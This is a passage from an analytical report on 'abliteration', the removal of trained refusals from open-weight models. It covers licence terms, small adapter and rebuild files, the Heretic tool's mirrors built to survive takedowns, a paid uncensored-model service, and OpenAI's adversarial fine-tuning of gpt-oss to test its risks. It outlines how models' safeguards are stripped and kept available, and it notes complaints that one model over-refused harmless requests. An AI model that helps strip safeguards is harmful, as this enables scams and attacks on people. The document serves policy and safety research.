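The steering vector is further from the original. The programmer calculates it by running the model and recording its activations, so it depends on the model as a measurement depends on the thing measured. OpenRAIL-M mentions activations only where someone transfers them into another model, and a list of a few thousand numbers would not normally count as a model. Google's definition has the same gap. A lawyer for either developer would have a better argument that the vector is a work "based on" the original. That phrase is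 vague enough to include the vector, and perhaps many other things, such as a research paper's table of results.

A general removal tool is not a derivative of Llama, just as a photo editor is not a derivative of the pictures people open in it. Its author may still have promised Meta not to facilitate removal, but only if he accepted the Llama terms. If he included a ready-made vector for Llama with the program, the vector might be a derivative, but the rest of the code would not be.

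A programmer who has accepted Meta's terms has agreed not to remove safety measures or help others to do so, whether or not the file he publishes is a derivative. On the wider reading of the clause, he breaks that promise by removing the safety measures, even if he publishes nothing. The definition of a derivative mainly decides whether his file needs a copy of Meta's agreement and the word "Llama" in its name. His users accept Meta's terms in any case, because they need the original model to use an adapter or vector.

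This analysis may also explain why Heretic withdrew files that were clearly derivatives but kept a program that clearly wasn't one. The project could have decided this from the licence alone, whatever the notice demanded.

### The open-source objection

Meta has often called Llama open source, but critics object that a licence that restricts use is not open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires that a licence not discriminate against persons, groups or "fields of endeavor". It applied this test to Llama 2 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, and accused Meta of confusing open source with resources available to some users under some conditions. Its later article, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, reached the same conclusion about the Llama 3 licences.

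Slashdot's *FSF* reports an objection to the Llama 3.1 licence from the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software. The foundation argued that the licence claims powers for Meta that only democratically elected governments should exercise, by making law. The clause on safety measures, which Meta added to later versions, illustrates this objection. No legislature voted on it, and it contains no exception for research. It applies equally to a security researcher who removes Llama's refusals in order to test what the model knows and a fraudster who removes them to write scam messages.

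According to Tech Jacks Solutions' paraphrase, Meta has replied that its approach gives people the practical benefits of open source even if it does not meet every condition of the definition. The company's head of AI research went further and argued that open source licences should change, according to The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023). This argument has some merit. The standard licences date from a time when people mostly shared conventional programs, and a developer that can never recall its weights may reasonably want at least a written promise from those who take them.

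A fraudster with a private copy can ignore Meta's terms at little risk, because Meta is unlikely to learn of it. The terms have more force against people who publish openly under a known name. The Heretic project, for example, deleted its Llama models when Meta's representative wrote to it. Such publishers supply many other users, so pressure on them can make modified models somewhat harder to find. The pressure also affects researchers who want to follow the rules, like Young, who shared his checkpoints of restrictively licensed models only on request.

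Developers have begun to give up these restrictions. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0 instead of its custom terms, so the licence did not prohibit Weidmann from removing the model's safeguards, which he said he did within 90 minutes. Meta also chose Apache 2.0 in August for Muse Glimmer, its first new open-weight model after Llama. The programmer Willison (2026) called that licence a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". If someone uploads a version of Muse Glimmer with its refusals removed, Meta can still object to missing notices or to misuse of its trademarks, which Apache 2.0 does not license, but it can no longer cite a clause against removing safety measures.

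## Small files and recipes that replace modified checkpoints

Three years before Heretic deleted its Llama checkpoints, researchers were sharing changes to Meta's models without sharing the models themselves, in order to comply with a licence. Their work was unrelated to removing refusals. By 2026 people were using the same approach to save storage and to keep modified models available after a hosting platform deletes them.

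### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023 Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) presented Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions. CRFM announced the release of the training recipe and 52,000 example instructions with answers, and planned to release the weights later (Stanford CRFM, *Alpaca*, 2023). It gave three reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research, one of which was that LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial use.

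Alpaca's weights came out on 13 April as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, in Tatsu Lab's Hugging Face repository *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). To get a working model, users had to obtain LLaMA from Meta, convert it to another format and run a short program that combined it with the differences.

Vicuna, a chat model from the research group LMSYS, came out in the same form that spring. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the "delta model" cannot be used directly. The documentation for FastChat, the group's software, says LMSYS chose this form "to comply with the LLaMA model license" but doesn't name the relevant clause. Meta was approving researchers one at a time, so releasing the complete Vicuna weights would have passed Meta's model on to people it had not approved. Releasing only the difference from LLaMA's weights left that decision with Meta in principle, although somebody had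 already leaked the LLaMA weights.

Tatsu Lab says Alpaca's weight difference carries a Creative Commons non-commercial licence, whereas the European Open Source AI Index, which records how open AI models are, lists the assembled model under Meta's LLaMA agreement. The Stanford group apparently regarded the difference as its own work, which it could license as it liked.

LMSYS stopped releasing Vicuna as a delta before Meta changed its licence terms. Vicuna 1.3 was still based on the original LLaMA, but according to the European Open Source AI Index, users no longer had to combine it with anything. The old licence may therefore not have strictly required a delta, and LMSYS may have used one because it read the licence cautiously.

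In July 2023 Meta replaced the old restrictions with the *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023), which lets people distribute copies if they include a notice and follow the acceptable use policy. The next Vicuna, *vicuna 7b v1.5*, was a version of Llama 2 under that licence, so LMSYS did not need to release it as a delta.

Leaving Meta's weights out of a file no longer guarantees, as it seemed to in 2023, that the file falls outside Meta's terms. The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's answers to improve other language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a comparison of two later versions, describes a naming rule that applies to any published model trained on Llama's answers, even one that contains none of Meta's weights.

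### What a small file saves

The weight differences from 2023 saved little or no space, because a difference with one number for every weight is as large as the model. For LLaMA 7B, that is 7 billion numbers, or about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Adapters are much smaller than full copies of a model. According to the original LoRA paper, a complete customised copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes about 350 gigabytes, while an adapter takes about 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth as much. The adapter changes two grids of weights in each of GPT-3's 96 layers. Each grid measures 12,288 by 12,288, so a full correction to it would need about 151 million numbers. The adapter instead stores two thin grids for each correction, both 12,288 by four, which together hold 98,304 numbers. For all 192 corrections, this comes to about 19 million numbers, or 38 megabytes, close to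 the paper's rounded figure. A company with 100 customised versions of GPT-3 could therefore store one original and 100 adapters in about 354 gigabytes, instead of 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

Changes that remove refusals can be even smaller. In August 2026 a developer published one as a 478-kilobyte file. The modified checkpoint was 166.9 gigabytes, about 350,000 times as large.

| What someone shares | Its size | Size of the complete model |
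|---|---|---|
| Difference for LLaMA 7B, 2023 | About 14 GB, by calculation | About 14 GB |
| LoRA adapter for GPT-3 | About 35 MB | About 350 GB |
| Refusal-removing file, August 2026 | 478 KB | 166.9 GB |
| One release of the Heretic program | 200 to 300 KB | Depends on the user's model |
| Heretic rebuild record for one model | 9 KB | Depends on the model |

A file's size is a poor guide to what it can do. The Heretic program can modify many models, yet it is smaller than the August file, which was made for one model.

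These savings go mainly to publishers, hosting platforms and people who already have the original model. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the 166.9-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 3.7 hours to download, and the 478-kilobyte file takes a fraction of a second. But a newcomer still needs the original, which is about as large as the modified checkpoint if both are in the same format, so the total wait is about as long. Serving the checkpoint to 1,000 people means sending out about 167 terabytes, while serving them the small file takes less than half a gigabyte. Almost any publisher can afford that without help from a company like Hugging Face.

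### Heretic's rebuild records

Heretic began producing recipes with version 1.3, released on 5 May 2026. When users publish a model they have modified, the program offers to add a record of the software and hardware that produced it. According to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026), someone else can use this record to build a byte-identical copy of the model. A volunteer, Vinay Umrethe, wrote most of the code.

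Weidmann first presented the records as a way to check other people's claims, since anyone with a record can rebuild a model and test whether it performs as its maker says. Users had complained that they could not match the results he published. He also accused an unnamed competitor of selling a plagiarised copy of Heretic's work as something new. The announcement hinted at a later feature based on the records, but AutoKaam reported no link with takedowns.

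That feature was a backup system called the Grimoire. According to AI-Radar's *Heretic Grimoire*, Heretic 1.4 can save the records of all public Heretic models that have them to the user's computer. Rebuilding a model from its record typically takes about a minute, because the program doesn't have to repeat its long search for good settings.

If each of the 3,500 Heretic models that Weidmann counted in May had a record, the records would total about 32 megabytes. The checkpoints would total about 56 terabytes if each were the size of an 8-billion-weight model. The collection of records is incomplete because adding one is optional and Heretic versions before 1.3 did not produce them.

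AI-Radar reports that an application by Umrethe had preserved ten models that later disappeared from Hugging Face, so that people could recreate them. AI-Radar doesn't say who removed the models or why, and uploaders may have deleted some themselves. Ten is a small number compared with the thousands still online, but these cases show that deleting a checkpoint from a hosting platform need not make the model unavailable.

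Heretic 1.4 can also save a change as an adapter instead of a complete model. A user who wants to share a Heretic model can therefore choose among three of the six forms of release and switch between them easily.

### Copies in other countries

Weidmann wrote on GitHub that the Heretic Project needed infrastructure to ensure that "people everywhere have access to the Heretic source code", to models made with it and to its community. He rated the existing arrangements with coloured dots, giving models and community only red, and source code both red and orange because there was a second copy in Germany. Techyon's summary of the announcement about Meta's notice also mentions plans for more mirrors and for technical measures that, like the Grimoire, would keep Heretic models available without relying on any single provider.

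Each measure protects something different.

| Measure | What it preserves | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only copy on Codeberg, in Germany | The program's source code | Codeberg's rules |
| Release files on IPFS, a file-sharing network | Finished versions of the program | People who keep storing the files |
| Uploads to ModelScope, in China | A few complete modified checkpoints | ModelScope's rules |
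| Rebuild records and the Grimoire | The means to recreate particular checkpoints | The original weights and suitable software |

The copy on Codeberg protects the code from a decision by GitHub or an order that binds only American companies, but it also puts the code under the rules of an association whose members are suspicious of AI. In July 2026 they voted 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, which are written largely by AI models. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) argue in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* that language models endanger free software as a whole. Neither position is about removal tools, but both show that a host in another country may develop its own objections.

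IPFS has no central host that could remove a file. It identifies each file by a code calculated from the contents, so people can fetch the file from anyone who has it and check that nobody has altered it. A file disappears from the network if everyone stops storing it. Weidmann asked users to write down the codes and keep copies of the releases, which are small enough that users would hardly notice the space they take up.

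One person who replied to him warned that if GitHub removed the main repository, it would also remove the copies other users had made on GitHub. Another pointed out that Software Heritage, an archive of source code, already held both the GitHub and Codeberg versions. The Heretic Project was less well protected against the loss of its maintainer. Weidmann wrote that only he could change the main repository, and that he wanted to share this role eventually but worried about quality and security. A copied program keeps working on the models it already supports, but someone has to update it for models with new designs.

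None of these measures preserves the original models. If a developer withdraws a model and nobody has kept a copy, its rebuild record is useless. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, November 2026) describes an archive that uses BitTorrent to keep copies of open-weight models, especially those most likely to disappear. People must apply for access. Any adapter or rebuild record that depends on an archived model would also remain usable.

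### The case for treating the forms alike

People who see no real difference between a small file and a modified checkpoint can point out that a patch plus the original model gives the same answers as the checkpoint, as in the toy example with four weights. With a rebuild record, the user ends up with the checkpoint itself. In practice, small differences can arise, for instance because computers round numbers when they store a sum, or because someone attaches an adapter to a compressed copy of the model it was made for. These differences may matter to a researcher checking a published score, but someone who wants a model that answers harmful requests will hardly notice them.

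This argument holds for adapters and rebuild records if the user has the right software. It is weaker for steering vectors because the same vector can leave a model nearly unchanged or make it incoherent, depending on how strongly the hook applies it. With a published hook and tested settings, the argument holds almost as well for steering vectors.

Small files are also easier to copy. A checkpoint of 166.9 gigabytes needs a host willing to store it and pay for the traffic, which gives that host some control, while a file of 478 kilobytes fits in an email. Hugging Face could delete every modified version of a popular model and still serve the original to anyone who asked. In the August case, the original supplies more than 99.999 per cent of the data a user needs, and no rule against modified models applies to it. Deleting modified checkpoints while the small files circulate elsewhere therefore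 makes the modified model less convenient to get, but the host still distributes nearly all of the data.

Small files make private sharing easier but do much less to hide public sharing. An adapter's format doesn't reveal its purpose, but a publisher who wants many users has to say what the file does and which model it fits, since it is useless with any other. Moderators can read the same description, and hiding the file from them would also hide it from most of the people who might want it.

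Exact rebuilding may help a platform slightly, because a platform that keeps digital fingerprints of the files it deletes can recognise an identical copy when someone uploads it again. It can do nothing about a copy that stays on a private computer.

### The case for treating them differently

An adapter, a vector or a recipe generally contains no copy of the developer's work, which was presumably the point of the 2023 differences. This matters for copyright and for licence terms that apply to copies and derivatives. It doesn't affect misuse, because a scam does the same harm whether the scammer downloaded a modified model or combined the original with a small file.

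The point may matter less than it seems, even for copyright. The European Open Source AI Index describes the copyright status of the LLaMA weights behind Alpaca as unclear. If copyright doesn't protect weights at all, a developer must rely on its contract with users, which can forbid conduct that involves no copying, as Llama's does.

Small files are also useless without the exact original model. How much this limits misuse depends on who can get the original. In spring 2023, leaked copies aside, the requirement meant that only researchers whom Meta had approved could use Alpaca or Vicuna. Today most originals are free to download, sometimes after the user accepts a licence, so the requirement keeps out almost nobody. It would matter again if a developer withdrew a model after finding that it had a dangerous ability. Existing modified checkpoints would still work, but a small file would work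 only for people who had kept the original or could get it from an archive such as the one Alvy describes.

Withdrawing an original model would disable every small file that depends on it for anyone who doesn't already have a copy of the original, which its developer might welcome. But this would also take the model away from its legitimate users, and thousands of copies of a popular model would already exist. Withdrawal could still be worthwhile for a model that few people have downloaded, especially one too large for most of them to keep.

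A third difference is that users can undo the change at once by detaching the adapter or switching off the hook. A user with a modified checkpoint can also delete it and download the original, so the difference is only in time and storage. Reversibility doesn't stop anyone who wants the refusals gone, and it may even suit them better, because one stored copy of the model then serves for both ordinary work and requests the developer meant it to decline. But it could matter in a licence dispute, because the user of a vector, unlike the owner of a modified checkpoint, can argue that they never altered the developer's weights.

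The most important difference for misuse is the extra work for the user. In 2023 this was a real obstacle, because assembling Alpaca meant converting weights between formats and running a program. By 2026 attaching an adapter took little more than loading a second file, and Heretic could rebuild a model in about a minute. Neither is hard for someone who already uses such software, but many people who have only opened a chat program couldn't do either.

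Many of the repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* held compressed copies, which run on smaller computers. This is some indirect evidence that convenience matters, since uploaders would probably not make these copies if users were happy to prepare the files themselves. Applying a rebuild record or an adapter usually requires a computer that can hold the model it was made for, at least while the change is made. A person with an ordinary laptop may be able to run the compressed version of a large model but not create it, and so may depend on someone else to upload a ready-made checkpoint.

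Withholding the modified checkpoint hinders people who can't use the small files themselves, but only until someone else uploads one, which probably takes longest for models that are unpopular or expensive to host. Even without an upload, a later program for running models at home could attach the files automatically, so these people could use them without any change to what the original publisher released.

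## Abliteration.ai: selling access instead of files

People who can't attach an adapter or rebuild a checkpoint can pay someone else to run a modified model. At the end of August 2026, Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released the original as an open-weight model earlier that month. Customers use a web page or connect their own software through an API. The company runs the model itself and doesn't offer the modified weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Customers therefore get the model's answers but no checkpoint, adapter or tool to pass on.

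### The service as a set of controls

TechCrunch reported the launch, and SC Media summarised the story in *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company offers the model for offensive cyber operations, testing AI agents and red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). On its page for security teams, *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, the company reports a 3% refusal rate on a test of harmful requests. It charges about $5 per million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thousand 500-word answers, at roughly 700 tokens each, would cost about $3.50.

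Price therefore keeps almost nobody out, but the company does block a few kinds of content. A spokesperson said its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and can't make images or video, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. SC Media adds that the company is working on preventing violence. The table lists the controls and whom each one can restrain.

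| Control | What Abliteration.ai does | Whom it can restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked subjects | Blocks text on child sexual abuse and self-harm | Every customer |
| Terms of use | Requires lawful use and written authorisation for any system a customer targets | Customers who keep their word |
| Customer-set rules | Sells a separate product for writing them | The customer's own staff and users |
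| Identity | Relies on payment details | Customers who fear that someone could trace a payment |
| Records | Stores no requests or answers by default | Nobody, unless a customer chooses to keep logs |
| Suspension | Investigates abuse and can suspend accounts | Customers whose abuse comes to its attention |

The company's Policy Gateway lets customers set rules that allow, refuse, rewrite or escalate a request, or remove sensitive details from it. The company's home page, Abliteration.ai's *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, advertises the product with the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." In the company's examples, the rules allow a security team's request for attack code and refuse a request for help harassing a co-worker. The product suits an employer that wants to give its security staff more freedom than its other staff. It doesn't stop a customer who intends harm, because that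 customer either writes the rules or doesn't buy the product.

According to a co-founder who goes by Devon, payment details are also the only way the company identifies its customers. They are weak evidence of identity, since criminals can pay with stolen cards. The home page invites visitors to try the model for free, and the company may know nothing about these users unless it asks for a card first.

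The company says its policy of not storing requests or answers protects clients' confidential information. A security firm has good reason to want this, because its requests may describe unfixed holes in a client's network. But the policy also makes abuse harder to investigate, because a victim may complain weeks after the conversation that led to the crime, when the company may have no record of it. Customers who pay for Policy Gateway can keep audit logs of who made a request, which rule applied and why, but those who plan to misuse the service are unlikely to want them.

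### Whether defenders need such a model

Devon told TechCrunch that the company wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Attackers can already use models without refusals, so defenders who want to know what those attacks will look like need a model that will carry them out. If a model stops halfway through a test, the defender may also think a system is safer than it is. The company complains that refusals interrupt automated tests, and that a test that worked one week can fail the next because a provider has changed its moderation.

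According to Gizmodo, when Anthropic, a US AI company, released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests touching on cybersecurity and biology. Those complaints are a good reason to reduce mistaken refusals, but a poor reason to remove nearly all refusals, including those on subjects unrelated to a customer's work.

According to SC Media, some security firms value these models for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to train existing models further. Isaac and Gervais found that further training helped far more than suppressing a refusal direction, but their models were small and the training was for defensive work. A firm that runs offensive tests with a much larger model may encounter more refusals. Further training also requires data, computing power and someone who knows how to use them, whereas a customer of Abliteration.ai can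 keep its existing software and change the address and key it uses.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Kurtz said that open-weight models had become almost as good as the best closed ones, and that people could now get this capability whatever their intentions. NPR's report on abliterated models, in the version published by Michigan Public, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. CrowdStrike profits from fear of attacks, and Abliteration.ai profits just as directly from the belief that defenders need its model.

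Even if defenders need it, this justifies giving access only to defenders. Abliteration.ai names security teams, researchers and government contractors as its intended customers, but it currently has no reliable way to tell them apart from anyone else who signs up.

### Yoon's proposals

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI's abilities and dangers to the public, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to do harm. He proposes that hosting providers check their customers' identities and use classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and harmful ones. A classifier works separately from the model, so it can still block an answer after someone has removed the model's refusals.

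Criminal use is hard for a classifier to detect on a service for security work, because a permitted test and a crime can begin with the same request. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them from criminals. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the criminal requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 90 criminal requests and 999 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged request in 12 would come from a criminal. Blocking every flagged request would bring back the mistaken refusals that customers are paying to avoid. If the provider sent the flagged requests to a reviewer instead, the reviewer would often be unable to tell from the text alone who had permission.

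Identity checks supply some of the missing information. A reviewer who knows that a flagged account belongs to an established security firm can ask for the client's written authorisation, which Abliteration.ai's terms already require. The checks may also deter people who would only use the service anonymously. However, honest customers must trust the provider with their documents, and independent researchers may find it hard to prove that they are professionals. The checks also don't show what a customer intends to do, so they are most useful together with classifiers and at least a short-lived record of flagged requests.

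Asking customers to state their purpose is no substitute. Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models in a test it published in October. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that users got a usable response in just under 2 per cent of cases when they said they were terrorists and 16.9 per cent when they said they were safety researchers. A provider that relied on stated purposes would be vulnerable to customers who falsely claimed to be researchers.

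### Inspecting, logging and closing a service

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect, log or refuse it, or close the customer's account. It can also add a block for all customers at once. The publisher of a modified checkpoint or a removal tool can't do any of this once people have downloaded it. Platforms such as Hugging Face can still take files down, as Hugging Face did with one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker reports that plenty of others remain.

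Abliteration.ai blocks content involving child sexual abuse and self-harm. If the company published its modified weights with the same blocks, users could try to remove those blocks too. Because it keeps the weights private, customers have to find wording that gets past the blocks, and the company can respond when it learns of it.

A hosted service could also collect evidence of how people use these models, which upload and download counts don't provide. It could measure how many customers ask for help with crimes and how many do ordinary security work, and publish the totals without exposing anyone's requests. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This is somewhat reassuring, but private use is hard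 to observe. Abliteration.ai's current policy of not storing requests greatly limits the evidence it could provide.

Abliteration.ai keeps its weights private, but it also sells sets of training examples, including examples that other models refuse to write. Customers can use them to teach a classifier to recognise abuse, but someone could also use the harmful ones to train another model not to refuse. Writing such examples was the main work that the 2024 method saved. Abliteration.ai can inspect orders before filling them, which the publisher of a removal tool cannot do.

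Closing one company would not end access to the model either. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor quoted by Gizmodo, predicted a "grey market" of companies selling versions of other developers' models without their safeguards. Something like it already exists on one intermediary's website, which offers modified versions of GLM-5.3 from several providers under a single name and automatically reroutes requests when a provider is unavailable. A court or a cloud provider could act against the intermediary too, but if a rule applied to only one seller, its customers would mostly move to the others.

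### Duties for inference providers

Abliteration.ai is an inference provider, a company that runs models and sends back their answers. Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, argues that developers, model repositories, hosting platforms and inference providers should each have duties. He thinks inference providers are well placed to make proportionate checks on customers who run modified models at scale. In July 2026 he warned that someone could host a powerful model without refusals in a permissive country and offer it to anyone with an account. Abliteration.ai launched its GLM-5.3 service from California a few weeks later. Gizmodo reported that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities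 without regulation.

By October Hadley's organisation had a more specific proposal. It wants companies that host, serve, list or sell models to require verified identity from anyone using an abliterated or otherwise modified copy that fails an independent test. It also wants them to keep such copies out of search results, recommendations and app stores. Both requirements would apply to companies that sell access without releasing the weights, such as Abliteration.ai, as well as to sites that offer downloads.

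The proposal's effect would depend heavily on the choice of test. In Tech Against Terrorism's October test, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. All 13 abliterated models failed. A provider might pass by blocking requests about terrorism while still selling help with computer attacks to unidentified customers. The proposal would also leave out many unmodified models that answer dangerous questions. The National reports that 81 of the 134 models gave a complete answer, and at most 13 of those were abliterated.

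Duties on providers have the most effect on models too large for people to run themselves. Hadley's example has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per weight, it fills 1.4 terabytes and requires at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which hardly anyone has at home. Hadley regards this as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody with enough hardware decides to serve the model. A customer can also rent the processors and load a modified checkpoint directly. At the $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues cited for one processor in 2024, 18 would cost about $32 an hour. The rental company may not know which model is running, so it would have to rely mainly on knowing its customer.

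People can run small models without a provider. Tom's Hardware describes how a popular YouTuber used Heretic to remove the refusals from a 9-billion-parameter model he intended for home computers. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, less than the memory of many gaming graphics cards. Another small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark in its original form and about 3 after abliteration, according to CBS News. The benchmark measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer, so the low score doesn't establish that a small model is as dangerous as a large one. If serious harm requires the abilities of the largest models, checks at providers could prevent some of it, but they can't affect a scam or an attack plan that someone prepares with a small model on their own computer.

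## OpenAI's gpt-oss: assessing a release as if refusals were gone

No provider can check what people do with a model on their own computers, so the decision to publish the weights is the last one that applies to every copy. A cautious developer can assume that someone will remove the refusals and base the release decision on what the model could do without them. It then matters less whether someone later publishes a modified checkpoint or only a method, because the developer has already allowed for both. OpenAI followed this policy in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss.

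### How OpenAI altered its own model

Developers of open-weight models had commonly estimated misuse risk by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers object that such figures apply only to the released version, which an attacker can change. The researchers therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

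The attack was mainly further training. The researchers trained one version to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They also trained one version in biology and another in cybersecurity, because a determined attacker might do more than remove refusals.

OpenAI considered an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Few people who run Heretic at home have all of these resources. If this attacker can't make the model dangerous enough, weaker ones presumably can't either.

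OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. A model rates "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The researchers didn't train a separate version for self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far below the threshold in that category and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap.

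Wallace and colleagues kept the altered weights private and described the training only in outline. They acknowledged that even an outline could help attackers, but thought the benefits of being open about the process outweighed that risk. The BadLlama group made much the same choice in 2023.

### The biology tests

OpenAI used four main tests of biological knowledge. Three consisted mostly of harmless questions about skills that someone making a weapon would also need. The expert scores come from scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, except on the long-form questions, where OpenAI gives only an approximate expert level.

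| Test | Task | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that people seldom write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% for the experts together, 42% for the median expert | Below both |
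| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

The long-form questions show why the researchers object to refusal rates. The released model refused to answer them and scored zero, while the altered model beat the experts. The altered model improved in biology mostly because it no longer refused and was better at using a web browser. It still had difficulty finding mistakes in laboratory work, even though OpenAI had added training material for that task.

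OpenAI compared the altered model with a version of o3 without refusals. o3 is a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. According to Wallace and colleagues, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge as well. In both sets of results, the altered model was roughly as capable as o3 or a little weaker.

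The comparison with other open-weight models matters more for marginal risk, because people could already download those. OpenAI chose DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. On most tests at least one of them came close to gpt-oss, though both the original and the altered gpt-oss did clearly better on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI did not give these models the same extra training or a browser, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them. The real lead of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the measured one, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that it added little.

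SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further automated tests. On average the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for these tests, but they were competitive with the altered model in OpenAI's later comparison. Other companies' releases over a few weeks had thus reduced the risk that gpt-oss appeared to add. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well, since small increases in risk can add up.

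### The cybersecurity tests

For cybersecurity, OpenAI mainly used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the altered model on 264 challenges, then tested it on professional-level ones it had not seen. It had 12 attempts at each and needed to succeed only once. It scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its lead over the unaltered gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

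The researchers also tested whether models could plan and complete a whole attack on each of five simulated computer networks. No model succeeded on any of them without hints. An expert could probably have completed all five attacks, though OpenAI did not test this.

Removing refusals made no difference here because the original gpt-oss refused none of the cybersecurity tasks. It failed for other reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. More attempts would help an attacker somewhat, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but would risk discovery on a live system.

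### Outside review and the decision to release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. The reviewers read a draft and some unpublished details, had an hour to question the researchers, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. As a result, it added training data on laboratory mistakes and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures a model could not have found online.

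OpenAI declined to rerun every test with a stronger set-up in which the model makes several attempts and picks the best. It had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. This leaves some doubt about whether the study found the model's upper limit, which was its purpose.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision. They also list reasons a real attacker might do better: their own training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out before training. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points.

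The decision considered only severe harm. OpenAI released gpt-oss knowing that people could make it comply with almost any request, including requests for scam messages or harassment. Its tests can support the claim that removing refusals would not cause the kinds of catastrophe it examined, but they don't estimate how much everyday misuse would follow.

### What Google and Meta told the Financial Times

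Google and Meta have said less than OpenAI about how they account for refusal removal. When the Financial Times reported in May 2026 that it had stripped a Meta model of its safeguards, Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". In the version published by The Irish Times, Google added that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. It did not say whether those evaluations include testing versions of the models with refusals removed.

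Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that Meta assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. If Meta considers a model's risk "catastrophic", it keeps the model private unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the risk. This sounds similar to OpenAI's policy, but the two would differ greatly if Meta counted trained refusals as one of those ways, and the person did not say whether it does.

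All three companies accept, at least implicitly, that refusals alone don't make an open release safe, but only OpenAI backs its position with published results that outsiders can examine. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it against hostile further training before release.

### Hadley's proposal, and whether OpenAI had already met it

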